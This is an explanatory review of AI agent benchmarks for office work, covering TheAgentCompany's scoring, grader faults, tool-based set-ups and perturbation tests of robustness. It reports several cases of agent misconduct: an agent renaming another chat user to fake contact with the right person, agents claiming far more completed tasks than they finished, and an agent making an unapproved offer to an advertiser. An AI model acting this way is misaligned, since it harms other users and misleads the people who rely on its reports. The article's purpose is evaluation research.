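One project-management task is worth 5 points. The agent has to open the analytics page in Plane (1 point), collect six figures such as the number of unassigned issues (3 points), and post a summary in a RocketChat channel called #kudos (1 point). Suppose it collects everything correctly but posts the summary in the wrong channel. It has earned 4 of 5 points, so its partial score is

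0.5 × (4 ÷ 5) + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4

Using the right channel would have raised the score to 1. The last point is therefore worth 0.6, and each of the first four is worth 0.1. Xu and colleagues chose this formula to give agents a strong incentive to finish.

The formula is easy to misread. Inspect Evals' *The Agent Company*, part of a UK government collection of AI tests, adapts ten of the tasks and lists the results of an earlier run by Claude Sonnet 4. In that run, Sonnet 4 earned 7 of 8 points on a database task and scored 0.44, which is correct because the formula gives half of 7/8. A note beside the score suggests that it may be an error, on the grounds that 7 of 8 points should give at least 0.75. The adapted version gives another model 0.75 for 6 of 8 points on the same task, so its scores can't be compared directly with the original scores.

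### Thirty per cent of the tasks or half of the points

In the first version, the best agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and completed 24.0% of the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro later completed 30.3% and scored 39.3% with partial credit. Both models are now several generations old.

Together, the two scores show how far an agent got on the tasks it failed. Let F be the share of tasks it completed, P its average partial score, and r the average share of points it earned on failed tasks. A completed task contributes 1 to the average, and a failed one contributes half of its share of points:

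P = F + (1 − F) × r ÷ 2

Solving for r gives

r = 2(P − F) ÷ (1 − F)

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this is 2 × (0.393 − 0.303) ÷ 0.697, or 0.26, so the agent earned about a quarter of the points on the tasks it failed. The same arithmetic gives the agent's average share of points across all tasks, without the penalty for unfinished work. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last two columns are calculated from the first two.

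| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score | Points, all tasks | Points, failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.6 | 16.7 | 24.8 | 17.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.0 | 34.4 | 44.8 | 27.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.3 | 36.4 | 46.5 | 27.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3 | 39.3 | 48.3 | 25.8 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro earned nearly half of the available points but failed 70% of the tasks, so its result could be reported favorably or unfavorably without being false. The full completion rate is more useful to someone who wants to hand over a task without checking on it. Partial credit matters more if a person can take over where the agent stopped, but a quarter of the points may not save that person much time, because some of the easiest points are for first steps such as opening a page or downloading code.

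Newer benchmarks also show large gaps between partial and finished work. In *DeliverBench* (2026), which sets professional projects with several stages, Claude Opus 5 scored 79.8 out of 100 on intermediate work but 65.0 on the final delivery. *MacAgentBench* (2026), which tests office and desktop tasks on Macs, includes checkpoints that confirm the agent left existing files alone, so an agent that does nothing still gets a small score. TheAgentCompany seems less exposed to this problem, since Amazon's Nova Pro, one of the weakest models tested, earned no points on the 15 administrative tasks.

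The rise from 24.0% to 30.3% is by itself weak evidence of progress. With 175 tasks, the difference has a margin of error of about 9 points, and the later agents used a newer version of the OpenHands scaffold.

### A pop-up, an ignored suggestion and a renamed user

Xu and colleagues also describe mistakes that people would rarely make. These mistakes are useful examples of brittleness because they happened in runs with no deliberate perturbation.

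The first involves a welcome message that ownCloud displays over the page. A person would click the "x" and carry on, but OpenHands, which read web pages as text, often failed to close the message and got stuck. The scaffold OWL RolePlay, which worked from images of the page, had less trouble with the message but got lost more often in complicated menus.

In another task, the agent asked a colleague named Alex whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex suggested Chen Xinyi, but the agent treated the task as finished without ever writing to her.

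In the strangest case, an agent couldn't find the person it was supposed to contact on RocketChat, so it renamed another user to match the name in the instructions. This was an attempt to pass without doing the task, and it might work if the grading program checks only whether the agent messaged a user with the right name. In a real company, it would also cause trouble for the account's owner. TheAgentCompany has no general penalty for such damage. *ShellBench* (2026) compares seven sets of professional tasks, including TheAgentCompany, and only one has a safety component.

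Xu and colleagues don't report how often each mistake occurred, but the results for the four services give a rough idea of how much ownCloud mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 9 of the 70 tasks that needed ownCloud (13%) and 44 of the other 105 (42%). The pop-up can't explain the whole difference, because many ownCloud tasks also involve spreadsheets and scanned documents. To isolate its effect, someone would have to rerun the same 70 tasks with the pop-up already closed.

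The pop-up makes the benchmark unfair if the score is meant to measure how well an agent fills in a spreadsheet, because an agent that never reaches the spreadsheet gets a score that is too low. The failure is a valid result, however, if the benchmark is meant to test unsupervised office work, since real software is full of such messages. Xu and colleagues take the second view and list pop-ups among the distractions that make their environment realistic.

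### Better at programming than at paperwork

The agents did best on work that many people would find hard. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's results by type of work, in percent.

| Type of work | Number of tasks | Completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project management | 28 | 39.3 | 52.6 |
| Programming | 69 | 37.7 | 45.1 |
| Human resources | 29 | 34.5 | 45.0 |
| Data science | 14 | 14.3 | 20.1 |
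| Administration | 15 | 13.3 | 19.2 |
| Other | 8 | 12.5 | 20.2 |
| Finance | 12 | 8.3 | 21.6 |

Some of these groups are very small, and the finance figure represents a single completed task. Gemini completed 3 of the 27 administrative and finance tasks combined (11%) and 26 of the 69 programming tasks (38%). The 27-point gap is larger than its margin of error of about 17 points. The two Claude models in the earlier table had the same weakness, completing one and two of the 27 administrative and finance tasks.

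One finance task is to fill in a section of a US tax form for research credits. The agent must combine two data files, consult the official instructions and ask the finance director, David Wong, about two ambiguous questions. None of this requires a database engineer's specialist knowledge. Xu and colleagues suggest that AI developers have focused on programming, which has prominent benchmarks and plenty of public training data, while companies keep their administrative and financial records private.

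That is plausible, but the benchmark can't confirm it. Administrative and finance tasks also tend to involve documents, and agents did worst on ownCloud, so the low scores could come from trouble with the interface rather than the work. Xu and colleagues publish results by type of work and by service, but not for the two combined.

The mix of tasks also affects the headline score. Programming makes up 39% of the benchmark. If all seven types of work counted equally, Gemini's success rate would be 23% instead of 30%. Neither figure estimates its success rate in a typical office, because neither mix of tasks was chosen to match one.

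### Two scaffolds, and tools in place of a browser

GPT-4o completed 8.6% of the tasks with OpenHands and 4.0% with OWL RolePlay. OpenHands uses one agent, while OWL divides the work among several. OWL's main agent handed browsing to a specialist agent, which often ran out of steps before it finished. When the main agent tried again with a new plan, the specialist often failed to continue from where it had stopped.

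This is a reasonable explanation for the lower score, but the percentages represent 15 and 7 tasks, and the 4.6-point gap between them is within its margin of error of about 5 points. The OWL run also used a second OpenAI model, o3-mini, so the scaffold wasn't the only difference.

*TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison. The researchers replaced the browser with task-specific tools, commands that perform one operation directly, such as sending a message or listing the issues in a project. The tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting language models to other software. The researchers adapted all 175 tasks and tested six models in three set-ups.

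- **Browser.** The agent used OpenHands with its text-based browser.
- **Tool search.** The agent had no browser and had to find tools by searching a collection of more than 18,000.
- **Tools supplied.** The researchers gave the agent a short list of the tools that each task required.

Tool search takes some planning. In one run, the agent found a tool for sending a message, saw that it required a username, and searched for another tool that could look one up. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

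| Model | Browser | Tool search | Tools supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.0 | 27.4 | 36.0 |
| o3 | 22.9 | 37.1 | 40.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 24.6 | 22.9 | 38.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 31.4 | 39.4 | 48.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.9 | 39.4 | 47.4 |
| GPT-5 | 40.0 | 42.3 | 44.6 |

On average, the models completed 29% of the tasks with a browser, 35% with tool search and 43% with the tools supplied. Supplying the right tools is unrealistically helpful, because the list is also a hint about how to do the task. Tool search gives no such hint, yet it raised o3's success rate by 14 points. More than a third of the tasks that o3 could complete with tool search were therefore impossible or nearly impossible for it with a browser, even though the office work was essentially the same.

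The comparison is imperfect because the original instructions and graders assumed a browser, and the researchers had to revise them. The gain was also uneven. GPT-5 improved by only 2 points with tool search, and GPT-5-mini did slightly worse. GPT-5 led Opus 4.1 by 9 points with a browser and trailed it by 3 when both had the right tools, though neither gap exceeds its margin of error of about 10 points. The researchers also had to switch off Opus 4.1's extended reasoning because it didn't work with OpenHands, so the model's scores may be too low.

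Agents with better tools still made careless mistakes like those in the original runs. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues examined tasks that GPT-4.1 completed when given the tools but failed when it had to search for them. In a third of these failures, the agent settled for a tool that looked relevant. For example, it posted in a channel and tagged the person instead of sending the required direct message. In half of the failures, it found the right tools but didn't follow all of the instructions. For instance, it deleted only some of the code repositories when told to delete all of them.

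The researchers also wrote 17 new tasks on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. Ten needed one specific action, and the three best models completed nine of them. The other seven required the agent to solve a larger problem, such as repairing a broken application, and no model completed more than one. The agents often assumed that a fault had its most common cause and didn't check whether their repair had worked. Seven tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the contrast suggests that finding the right command was no longer the main difficulty for the best models.

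### No human scores, and graders that reject correct answers

People completed every task to confirm that it was possible, but Xu and colleagues did not record how well these people performed. Because a task can take from ten minutes to several hours, hiring enough qualified people would have cost too much. Some administrative and human-resources tasks contain deliberate traps that could also catch a person. A competent new employee might therefore score well below 100% on a first attempt, and nobody knows how far 30% is from what that employee would score.

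The team also wrote all the tasks, partly from their own experience. Two human-resources and administration professionals helped with the 56 tasks in administration, human resources and finance. The researchers favoured tasks with clear goals, because programs can grade those, and left out creative work such as thinking up a new product. They warn against using the results to judge whether a whole job could be automated.

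Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for every colleague and every model-graded checkpoint keeps conditions the same for all agents, but it ties the benchmark to a model from October 2024. If researchers replace it, the new colleagues may give clearer hints and the new grader may be stricter, so old and new scores will no longer be strictly comparable. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking tasks, gives an idea of the size of this effect. In its multi-turn tasks, changing the grading model moved the lead in partial credit from Claude Opus to Gemini, but only by 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Opus kept the highest rate of full passes under both graders.

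Xu and colleagues checked an early version of the 41 tasks that involve simulated colleagues and found a problem in only one run. They may have missed subtler errors. In the published example, Alex says that Chen Xinyi works on the frontend team, but the company's staff list gives her job as human resources manager. This error doesn't excuse the agent for ignoring Alex's suggestion, but in another task a wrong job title could send an agent to the wrong person.

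The ordinary grading programs may be a bigger problem. According to Inspect Evals, many of those it has adapted are faulty. Some reject correct answers over small formatting differences, and others require results that the instructions don't mention. Inspect Evals names three tasks as examples, and Claude Sonnet 4 earned no points on any of them in the earlier run. Faulty grading may not be the only reason, since Claude Haiku 4.5 still earned no points on one of the three, a set of questions about a research paper, under an improved grader.

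These faults make scores too low. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that they are common in difficult tasks. Reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidate tasks from more than 30 agent benchmarks as broken. If about a third of the 122 tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed were also broken, its success rate on the sound tasks would be about 40% instead of 30%. This is only an illustration, because the true share of broken tasks in TheAgentCompany is unknown.

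### Scores from 2025 and the agents of late 2026

The newest comparable scores come from TheMCPCompany, published in October 2025. GPT-5 completed 40.0% of the tasks with a browser, and Opus 4.1 completed 48.0% when given the right tools. No model released in 2026 seems to have a public score on the full set. Harbor, a system for running agent benchmarks, now offers a version with 174 of the tasks, so testing current models should be fairly easy.

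Old scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. On WorkBench, another simulated office, the best agent completed 43% of tasks in March 2024 and 98% in June 2026, according to *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026). Harmful mistakes, such as emailing the wrong person, fell from 26% of tasks to 1.9%. The researchers repaired some of the benchmark's data and code between the two tests, which may explain part of the 55-point rise but is unlikely to explain all of it.

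Agents still have room to improve on newer office benchmarks. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which also uses simulated colleagues, the best agent completed 68.2% of tasks in a single run. Some failures could do harm, as when some runs of one task made an advertiser an offer that nobody had approved. In *EverydayBench* (2026), which covers everyday digital work such as planning and comparing options, the best agents passed 54.5% of tasks. A result fails if it is weak on any one criterion, and only 32.3% of all runs passed even though average quality was often high.

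### Whether a low score here contradicts high scores elsewhere

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores on Online-Mind2Web and TheAgentCompany can be roughly compared. It completed 56.3% of Online-Mind2Web's tasks in Anthropic's own browsing set-up, as graded by humans, and 26.3% of TheAgentCompany's tasks in the OpenHands scaffold. The scaffolds differed as well as the tasks, so the 30-point gap doesn't show that the web score was inflated.

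The length of the tasks may account for much of the gap. The same model completed 32.4% of Online-Mind2Web's hard tasks, which take a person at least 11 steps, and that is close to its score in the simulated office. Its runs in the office averaged 28 steps, although these are calls to the model and can't be compared directly with a person's clicks. Long tasks are hard partly because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, and one uncorrected error ruins the task, it completes 59% of five-step tasks but only 35% of ten-step tasks. An agent can therefore score well on short tasks and badly on long ones without either score being wrong.

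The low scores contradict the broader claim that agents which do well on web benchmarks can handle office software in general. An agent that can't close a welcome message can't do that, however well it scores on other websites.

The low scores don't show that progress was an illusion. Among agents that used OpenHands with a browser, the best success rate rose from 24.0% in the first version to 40.0% in TheMCPCompany. This 16-point gain exceeds its margin of error of about 10 points, though newer versions of OpenHands and changes to the tasks may have contributed to it.

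## Perturbation tests: changing the instruction, the tools or the page

A perturbation test deliberately checks an agent's robustness, which the welcome message in TheAgentCompany tested by accident. Researchers run an agent on a task as written, change something that shouldn't affect the result, run the agent again and compare the two outcomes.

Four benchmarks from 2026 test agents by changing the instruction, the tools or the page. Agents lost less than 5 percentage points to typing errors but about half of their score when a website began to require double clicks. Some of these losses are due to the agents' fragility, and others to unfair changes or chance.

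### What makes a perturbation fair

A perturbation should leave the task solvable and its correct result unchanged. A fair one should also change only one thing and barely slow down a competent person.

If a change makes the task unsolvable or alters its answer, the agent's failure is the tester's fault. When several things change at once, nobody can tell which one mattered. Checking that people do as well on the changed task as on the original helps distinguish a fragile agent from a task that has become harder for everyone.

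*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026; not the team behind TheAgentCompany) builds most of these conditions into a procedure. One language model writes the change, and another checks that only the intended part changed, that the goal and expected answer are the same, that the answer can still be reached, and that the task still runs. If a change fails any check, the procedure generates a new one.

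In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how perturbations affect people by having computer science graduate students do web tasks under each one. The students passed every task, averaging 7.0 steps on the normal pages and 7.0 to 10.3 on the altered ones.

Some changes, such as renaming a button, are fair only in certain circumstances. People would still recognise a "Submit" button renamed "Send", but "Option 3" would leave them guessing. Even "Send" is unfair if the instruction tells the agent to click "Submit", because the instruction is then wrong, or if the grader checks for a button called "Submit", because it would then fail an agent that did the job properly.

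Removing a search result is fair if the agent can find the same fact elsewhere. In a similar AgentPerturb task, the agent has to calculate how much value a company adds by buying a smaller one. The answer is the smaller company's earnings, $466 million, multiplied by the difference between two valuation multiples, 17.1 and 4.5. The perturbation deletes 17.1 from the notes the agent inherits, but the number still appears twice in a slide deck. The agent never looked for it and reported 4.5 × $466 million, or $2,097 million, instead of $5,871.6 million.

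If the deleted source had been the only one with the number, the right response would have been "I can't find this", and a grader that still required the number would have marked an honest agent wrong. For the same reason, the tests with corrupted search evidence on BrowseComp questions needed a score that gives credit for abstaining.

A tool that times out once and then works is also a fair test, because most people would try again. A tool that fails permanently is fair only if another tool can do the job or the grader accepts a report of the fault. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentRobustBench* that a small model recovered from a single timeout in 47.7% of cases, but in only 14.6% when the timeout recurred up to three times. Some of that drop may reflect good judgement, since reporting a fault eventually makes more sense than retrying.

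In the same benchmark, the agent can get an error message that its login details are invalid or expired, but the grader gives credit only for making the correct call again. An agent that sensibly asks the user for new details fails.

### Six things to change

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added disturbances to existing tests of customer service, everyday services and factual search. (This team is also different from the one that studied search-time contamination.) Together, the four benchmarks cover six kinds of change.

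| What changes | Example | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The request contains typing errors | Zhou and colleagues |
| Tool description | A false note limits the file types that a tool can read | Xu and colleagues |
| Tool response | A reservation record arrives with fields missing | Wang and colleagues |
| Page | Buttons are tilted or out of place | Bai and colleagues |
| Execution of an action | A click sometimes has no effect | Bai and colleagues |
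| User behaviour | A customer asking about luggage drifts on to meals and seats | Wang and colleagues |

User behaviour is the hardest to change fairly, because changing what a user says may also change what they are asking for. In one AgentNoiseBench example, the original customer wants to know how many suitcases the reservation includes, while the altered customer also asks how to avoid the fee for an extra one.

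### Four measures that can disagree

Let C be an agent's success rate without perturbation, and P its mean success rate over all perturbations. The absolute drop is C − P, and the retention ratio is P ÷ C. Worst-case success is the lowest success rate under any single perturbation. These measures can rank two agents differently, as in this invented example.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
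|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 90% | 60% | A |
| Reworded instruction | 90% | 47% | A |
| New page layout | 90% | 45% | A |
| Tool error | 36% | 43% | B |
| Mean over perturbations | 72% | 45% | A |
| Absolute drop | 18 points | 15 points | B |
| Retention ratio | 80% | 75% | A |
| Worst case | 36% | 43% | B |

Agent A is the better choice for most work, but Agent B is safer where tools often fail. The mean treats all three perturbations as equally common. None of the four benchmarks measures how often each perturbation occurs in ordinary use, so their averages don't estimate real-world success.

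The absolute drop makes weak agents look more robust than they are, because an agent that starts at 5% can't lose more than 5 points. The retention ratio corrects for this but becomes unstable when the starting score is low. In one AgentPerturb test, the model Qwen3.8-Max fell from 12.0% to 7.1%, losing 41% of its score. But it had passed only three of 25 tasks at the start. With the same disturbed score, the loss would have been 11% if it had passed two and 56% if it had passed four.

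Worst-case success tends to look too low when there are many perturbations and few tasks. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task, and 12 perturbations have no effect on it. With 25 tasks per perturbation, the lowest of the 12 success rates would be about 34% on average.

### Pages that stop behaving as expected

For StressWeb, published in April 2026, Bai and colleagues built ten websites, including a shop, a calendar and an email service, and wrote 149 tasks for them. They ran each task on the normal site and under six perturbations. The score is the share of checkpoints passed (such as reaching the right page or filling in a field correctly), not the share of tasks completed. The table gives averages for eight models from 2025, calculated from their individual results.

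| Condition | Checkpoints passed | Retention ratio | Agents' steps | People's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal site | 54% | – | 62 | 7.0 |
| Cluttered page code | 50% | 93% | 64 | 7.0 |
| Actions fail at random | 46% | 86% | 67 | 10.3 |
| Distorted layout | 46% | 85% | 64 | 7.0 |
| Pop-ups | 43% | 80% | 73 | 9.7 |
| Double click needed, with a notice | 31% | 58% | 87 | 7.8 |
| Double click needed, no notice | 26% | 49% | 91 | 7.7 |

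Agents coped fairly well with ugly or cluttered pages. They did much worse when the page looked normal but buttons needed a double click to activate, with a single click only selecting them. Even when a notice explained the new rule, agents reached only 58% of their normal score.

Many agents kept repeating actions that had just failed. Without the notice, 96% of runs contained the same action at least twice in a row, compared with 58% on the normal site. One agent repeated an action 92 times. Agents also kept reporting success, and in the worst condition they claimed to have completed 5.3 times as many tasks as they actually had.

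Bai and colleagues stopped every run after 100 steps, and many runs probably hit this limit, since the averages were 87 and 91 steps. A higher limit might raise the scores somewhat, but it wouldn't help an agent stuck in a loop. The scaffold also may not have suited every model, since the older o4-mini passed more checkpoints on the normal site (61.4%) than GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5 (about 55% each).

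### Faulty tools and confusing users

AgentNoiseBench (Wang and colleagues, February 2026) uses customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and VitaBench tasks such as ordering a delivery. It also uses two sets of factual questions that take several searches to answer. Some perturbations made users vague or had them contradict themselves, add irrelevant details, change the subject or test the agent's limits. Others made tools fail or return incomplete, false, misleading or padded responses.

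The researchers tested about two dozen models, with four runs per task. The table gives average success rates, calculated from their main results.

| Tasks | Undisturbed | Disturbed tools | Disturbed users |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 64% | 42% | 56% |
| VitaBench | 41% | 32% | 33% |
| Factual questions | 36% | 29% | Not tested |

Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are much more sensitive to faulty tools than to confusing users. The τ²-bench results support this, with a loss of 22 points from faulty tools and 7 from confusing users, but on VitaBench the losses were almost equal, at 10 and 8 points.

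Faulty tools also reversed the order of the two best models on τ²-bench. Qwen3-Max with reasoning scored 87% to GPT-5.2's 81% on undisturbed tasks, but with faulty tools it scored 56% to GPT-5.2's 61%.

These losses are probably larger than typical faults would cause. The researchers kept revising the instructions for generating disturbances to find those that most reduced the score of OpenAI's o3 while leaving the tasks solvable, then tested every model with the result. Even so, o3 kept 81% of its τ²-bench score with disturbed tools, compared with an average of 66%. Milder faults may do little harm, since the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues found that most models cope with them.

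Some of the disturbances may also be unfair. In one example, the airline's system reports three bags in first class when the customer has one bag in economy. If the agent has no other way to check, "three" is a reasonable answer.

The paper also ranks the disturbances and lists outright tool failures as the most damaging. That ranking is unreliable because the detailed tables contain apparent errors. For example, o3's undisturbed score on delivery tasks is 39.0 in one table and 53.7 in another, and three models have identical results on one set of questions.

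AgentRobustBench, from May 2026, includes a simpler test of tool failure. Zhou and colleagues gave 21 models, most of them small, 199 single-request tasks. The software intercepted the first tool call, returned an error, and graded what the model did next. Accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points on average. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best-known model tested, fell from 71% to 43%.

In one example, a customer supplies an access token and asks for an account balance, but the balance tool times out. Instead of retrying the call, the model prompts the customer for the token again. Zhou and colleagues examined 808 failures by this model after tool errors and found that it made no further tool call in 47% of them and a wrong one in the rest.

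### Wrong, missing and superfluous information

In AgentRobustBench, typing errors and rewording lowered scores by less than 5 points for all 21 models. Adding tools with identical or similar names usually lowered scores by 10 to 20 points.

The largest reported loss, about 40 points, came from misleading information about tools, but many of these tests are unfair. In one, the user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the correct tool is originally "country_info.capital". The altered version adds "cou_info.cap" and counts it as the only correct choice, so a model fails if it sensibly uses the original tool, which is still available. Other versions add a preference to the user's request, such as using the cheapest option. These tests make up about a fifth of the altered cases, so they lower the benchmark's overall score without measuring robustness.

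The AgentPerturb tests, published in October 2026, cover longer professional work. Xu and colleagues used 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which is set in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, where agents work across several software applications. They altered one of four things: the user's request, the working procedures, the notes from earlier conversations, or the tool descriptions. For each, they tested three changes, removing information, adding irrelevant material, or introducing an error, for a total of 12 kinds of perturbation.

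All ten models used the same scaffold, OpenAI's Codex. APEX-Agents gives partial credit, while Toolathlon tasks are pass or fail. The table shows scores in percent, with the retention ratio in brackets.

| Model | APEX-Agents | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 (94) | 34.0 → 29.7 (87) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 (84) | 32.0 → 28.3 (88) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 (96) | 32.0 → 24.1 (75) |
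| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 (53) | 28.0 → 21.4 (76) |
| Kimi K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 (98) | 32.0 → 23.0 (72) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 68.0 → 58.4 (86) | 24.0 → 16.4 (68) |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 → 54.1 (85) | 16.0 → 8.3 (52) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 → 36.4 (57) | 12.0 → 7.1 (59) |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 (73) | 16.0 → 7.1 (44) |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 → 33.3 (59) | 24.0 → 18.7 (78) |
| Average | 70.3 → 55.0 (78) | 25.0 → 18.4 (74) |

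On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any other change, even though the agent could get that information by asking a simulated user. On APEX-Agents, errors in the procedures did the most damage, but only slightly more than several other changes.

The researchers also report that a false tool description hurt Hunyuan-3-High about four times as much as removing a tool. That is plausible, because a missing tool is obvious, while a false description causes no error message. But there were only 19 cases of each, so the losses of 21.1 and 5.3 points are net losses of four cases and one.

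Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a disturbed task after passing the normal version. In 27 of them, the model never flagged a value or conclusion as possibly wrong. The most common error, in 13 runs, was to accept a false value and carry it through to the answer. The researchers didn't examine successful runs in the same way, so it's unclear whether noticing a problem would have helped.

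The audit also doesn't explain most of this model's 41-point loss on APEX-Agents. Only ten of the 30 runs came from that benchmark, and they account for at most about 3 points because the benchmark had 300 disturbed runs. The rest of the loss presumably came from runs that lost only part of their credit.

Disturbances can also make successful runs use more tokens, which success rates don't measure. Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs used 73% more tokens on average when disturbed. The typical run used about the same number, but a few became very long.

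### How much of a loss is chance

Perturbation tests compare results on the same tasks, so the useful information is in the tasks whose outcome changes. If an agent loses b tasks and gains c out of n, then

drop = (b − c) / n

SE = √( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n

Suppose an agent passes 15 of 25 tasks normally. Under perturbation it fails six of those but passes two it had failed before, so its total falls to 11. The drop is 4/25, or 16 points, and the standard error is √(8 − 0.64) / 25, or about 11 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 5 points to a loss of 37. If each changed result were equally likely to be a loss or a gain, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur 29% of the time.

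Treating the two runs as unrelated samples would give a standard error of 14 points. Pairing them reduces the standard error, but 25 tasks are still too few to establish a 16-point drop.

Outcomes can also change between runs without any perturbation. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each task has a 24% chance of passing and then failing (0.6 × 0.4) and the same chance of failing and then passing, so its outcome changes on about 48% of tasks. On 25 tasks, that means about six losses and six gains. The six losses in the example are therefore no more than chance would produce.

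One normal run isn't enough to distinguish this agent from one that always passes the same 60% of tasks, so a perturbation test needs a second normal run as a control. Without it, a researcher who reads only the transcripts of tasks the agent used to pass and now fails may attribute chance failures to the perturbation.

For the agent with a 60% chance of success on every task, estimating the size of a drop to within 5 percentage points would take about 740 tasks with one run per task in each condition. Ten runs per task in each condition would reduce this to about 74 tasks, if the perturbation affects every task equally.

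AgentPerturb runs each task only once without perturbations. On Toolathlon, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed seven tasks in that normal run, then failed 20 of the 84 perturbed versions of those tasks. If the perturbations had no effect, the model would have about a 76% chance of passing each of the seven tasks, and it would pass all seven in a single normal run up to 15% of the time. Its apparent loss could therefore be partly or entirely due to a lucky normal run. Running each task 12 times without perturbations, as often as with them, would largely settle whether luck explains the loss.

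AgentPerturb is good evidence that these perturbations hurt agents' performance in general, but weak evidence about which model is most robust. All ten models scored lower on both benchmarks when perturbed. If the perturbations had no effect, about half of those 20 comparisons should have shown a gain.

Chance is less of a problem in AgentNoiseBench, which runs each task four times. AgentRobustBench uses settings that make a model give nearly the same output each time, though the choice of tasks still leaves some uncertainty.

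### Whether stronger models lose less

In AgentPerturb, Xu and colleagues found that models with higher scores on a general index of ability lost somewhat less. The top three models on that index, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, lost less than half as large a share of their benchmark scores as the other seven did on average. With only ten models, the relationship wasn't statistically significant on either benchmark.

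There were also large exceptions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash differ by one point on the index, but under perturbation they kept 96% and 53% of their APEX-Agents scores, respectively. Kimi K3 kept 98%, although its undisturbed score of 40% was the lowest. Most of its failures may have had another cause, such as the 30-minute time limit, which would have left fewer successes for the perturbations to undo.

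Larger models weren't reliably more robust in AgentRobustBench. LoopTool's 32-billion-parameter version scored 78% without disturbance, and its 8-billion-parameter version scored 71%. After tool errors, the larger version scored 38% and the smaller one 42%. In StressWeb, o4-mini scored highest on normal pages and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest, but they kept similar shares of their scores on perturbed pages, about 78% and 80%.

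Wang and colleagues report that models with reasoning switched on were less robust in most settings, and suggest that these models build elaborate explanations around false information. Their main results don't clearly show lower robustness. On τ²-bench with disturbed tools, reasoning models kept 69% of their average score, compared with 62% for the others. Reasoning models also did better on VitaBench but worse on the factual questions.

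Ordinary scores overstate progress if newer models lose more under perturbation than older ones, and understate it if they lose less. AgentPerturb includes two pairs of successive models. From GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.2, the APEX-Agents score rose by 16 points without perturbation and 19 with it. From Kimi K2.6 to K3, the Toolathlon score rose by 8 points without perturbation and about 7 with it. In each pair, the newer model scored lower than its predecessor on the other benchmark, even without perturbation. This evidence is too mixed and imprecise to show that ordinary scores overstate progress.

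### Fragile agents or harder tasks

A defender of ordinary benchmark scores could argue that perturbed tasks are just harder. Any agent does worse on harder tasks, so a lower score wouldn't be evidence of a special weakness.

The human results in StressWeb are good evidence that the perturbations did more than make tasks harder. If difficulty were the only factor, the perturbations that slowed people most should have hurt agents most, but the opposite happened. Random action failures made people take 47% more steps, while agents kept 86% of their score. The unannounced double-click rule made people take only 10% more steps, but agents lost half of their score.

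People dealt with the random failures by trying again. If each action fails 35% of the time, it takes 1.54 attempts on average (1 ÷ 0.65), so seven steps become about 10.8. The students needed 10.3. They presumably adapted to the double-click rule just as easily because they knew it from other software.

This comparison has limits. The students passed every task, so their success rate couldn't reveal a small increase in difficulty, and Bai and colleagues report steps but not time. Computer science students may also adapt faster than most people. A fuller test would compare agents' success rates on disturbed tasks that take people ten steps and on ordinary ten-step tasks. If agents did equally well on both, the extra steps would be enough to explain why disturbances lower their scores.

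The objection is stronger against the other three benchmarks, which have no comparable human results. It applies most to AgentNoiseBench, whose disturbances were chosen because they caused the most failures. In AgentPerturb, a person would also have to do extra work to search a slide deck for a missing number.

Even if a perturbed task is harder, the result still matters to someone who will use an agent under those conditions.

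### Training on perturbed tasks

Training an agent on perturbations might make it more robust in general, or it might only teach it to pass that particular test. Zhou and colleagues tested this on a model with 3 billion parameters, small by current standards. They took an existing training method that rewards the model for correct tool calls and replaced the ordinary examples with perturbed ones. They left out tool errors to see whether any improvement would carry over to them. The table shows accuracy in percent.

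| Test condition | Before training | Ordinary training | Perturbed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 60.8 | 63.8 | 64.3 |
| Typing errors and rewording | 59.4 | 61.8 | 63.4 |
| Confusing extra tools | 41.3 | 49.5 | 49.6 |
| Misleading tool information | 16.2 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Tool errors | 37.1 | 32.3 | 41.2 |

The largest gain was on misleading tool information, and it came mostly from practising on such cases. In a separate comparison, training only on typing errors, rewording and confusing tools raised accuracy from 18.8% to 23.0%. A training set of the same size that also included misleading information raised it to 30.3%, so about 4 of the 11.5 points carried over from other perturbations. Because many of these tests change which tool counts as correct, the model may partly have learned the benchmark's conventions.

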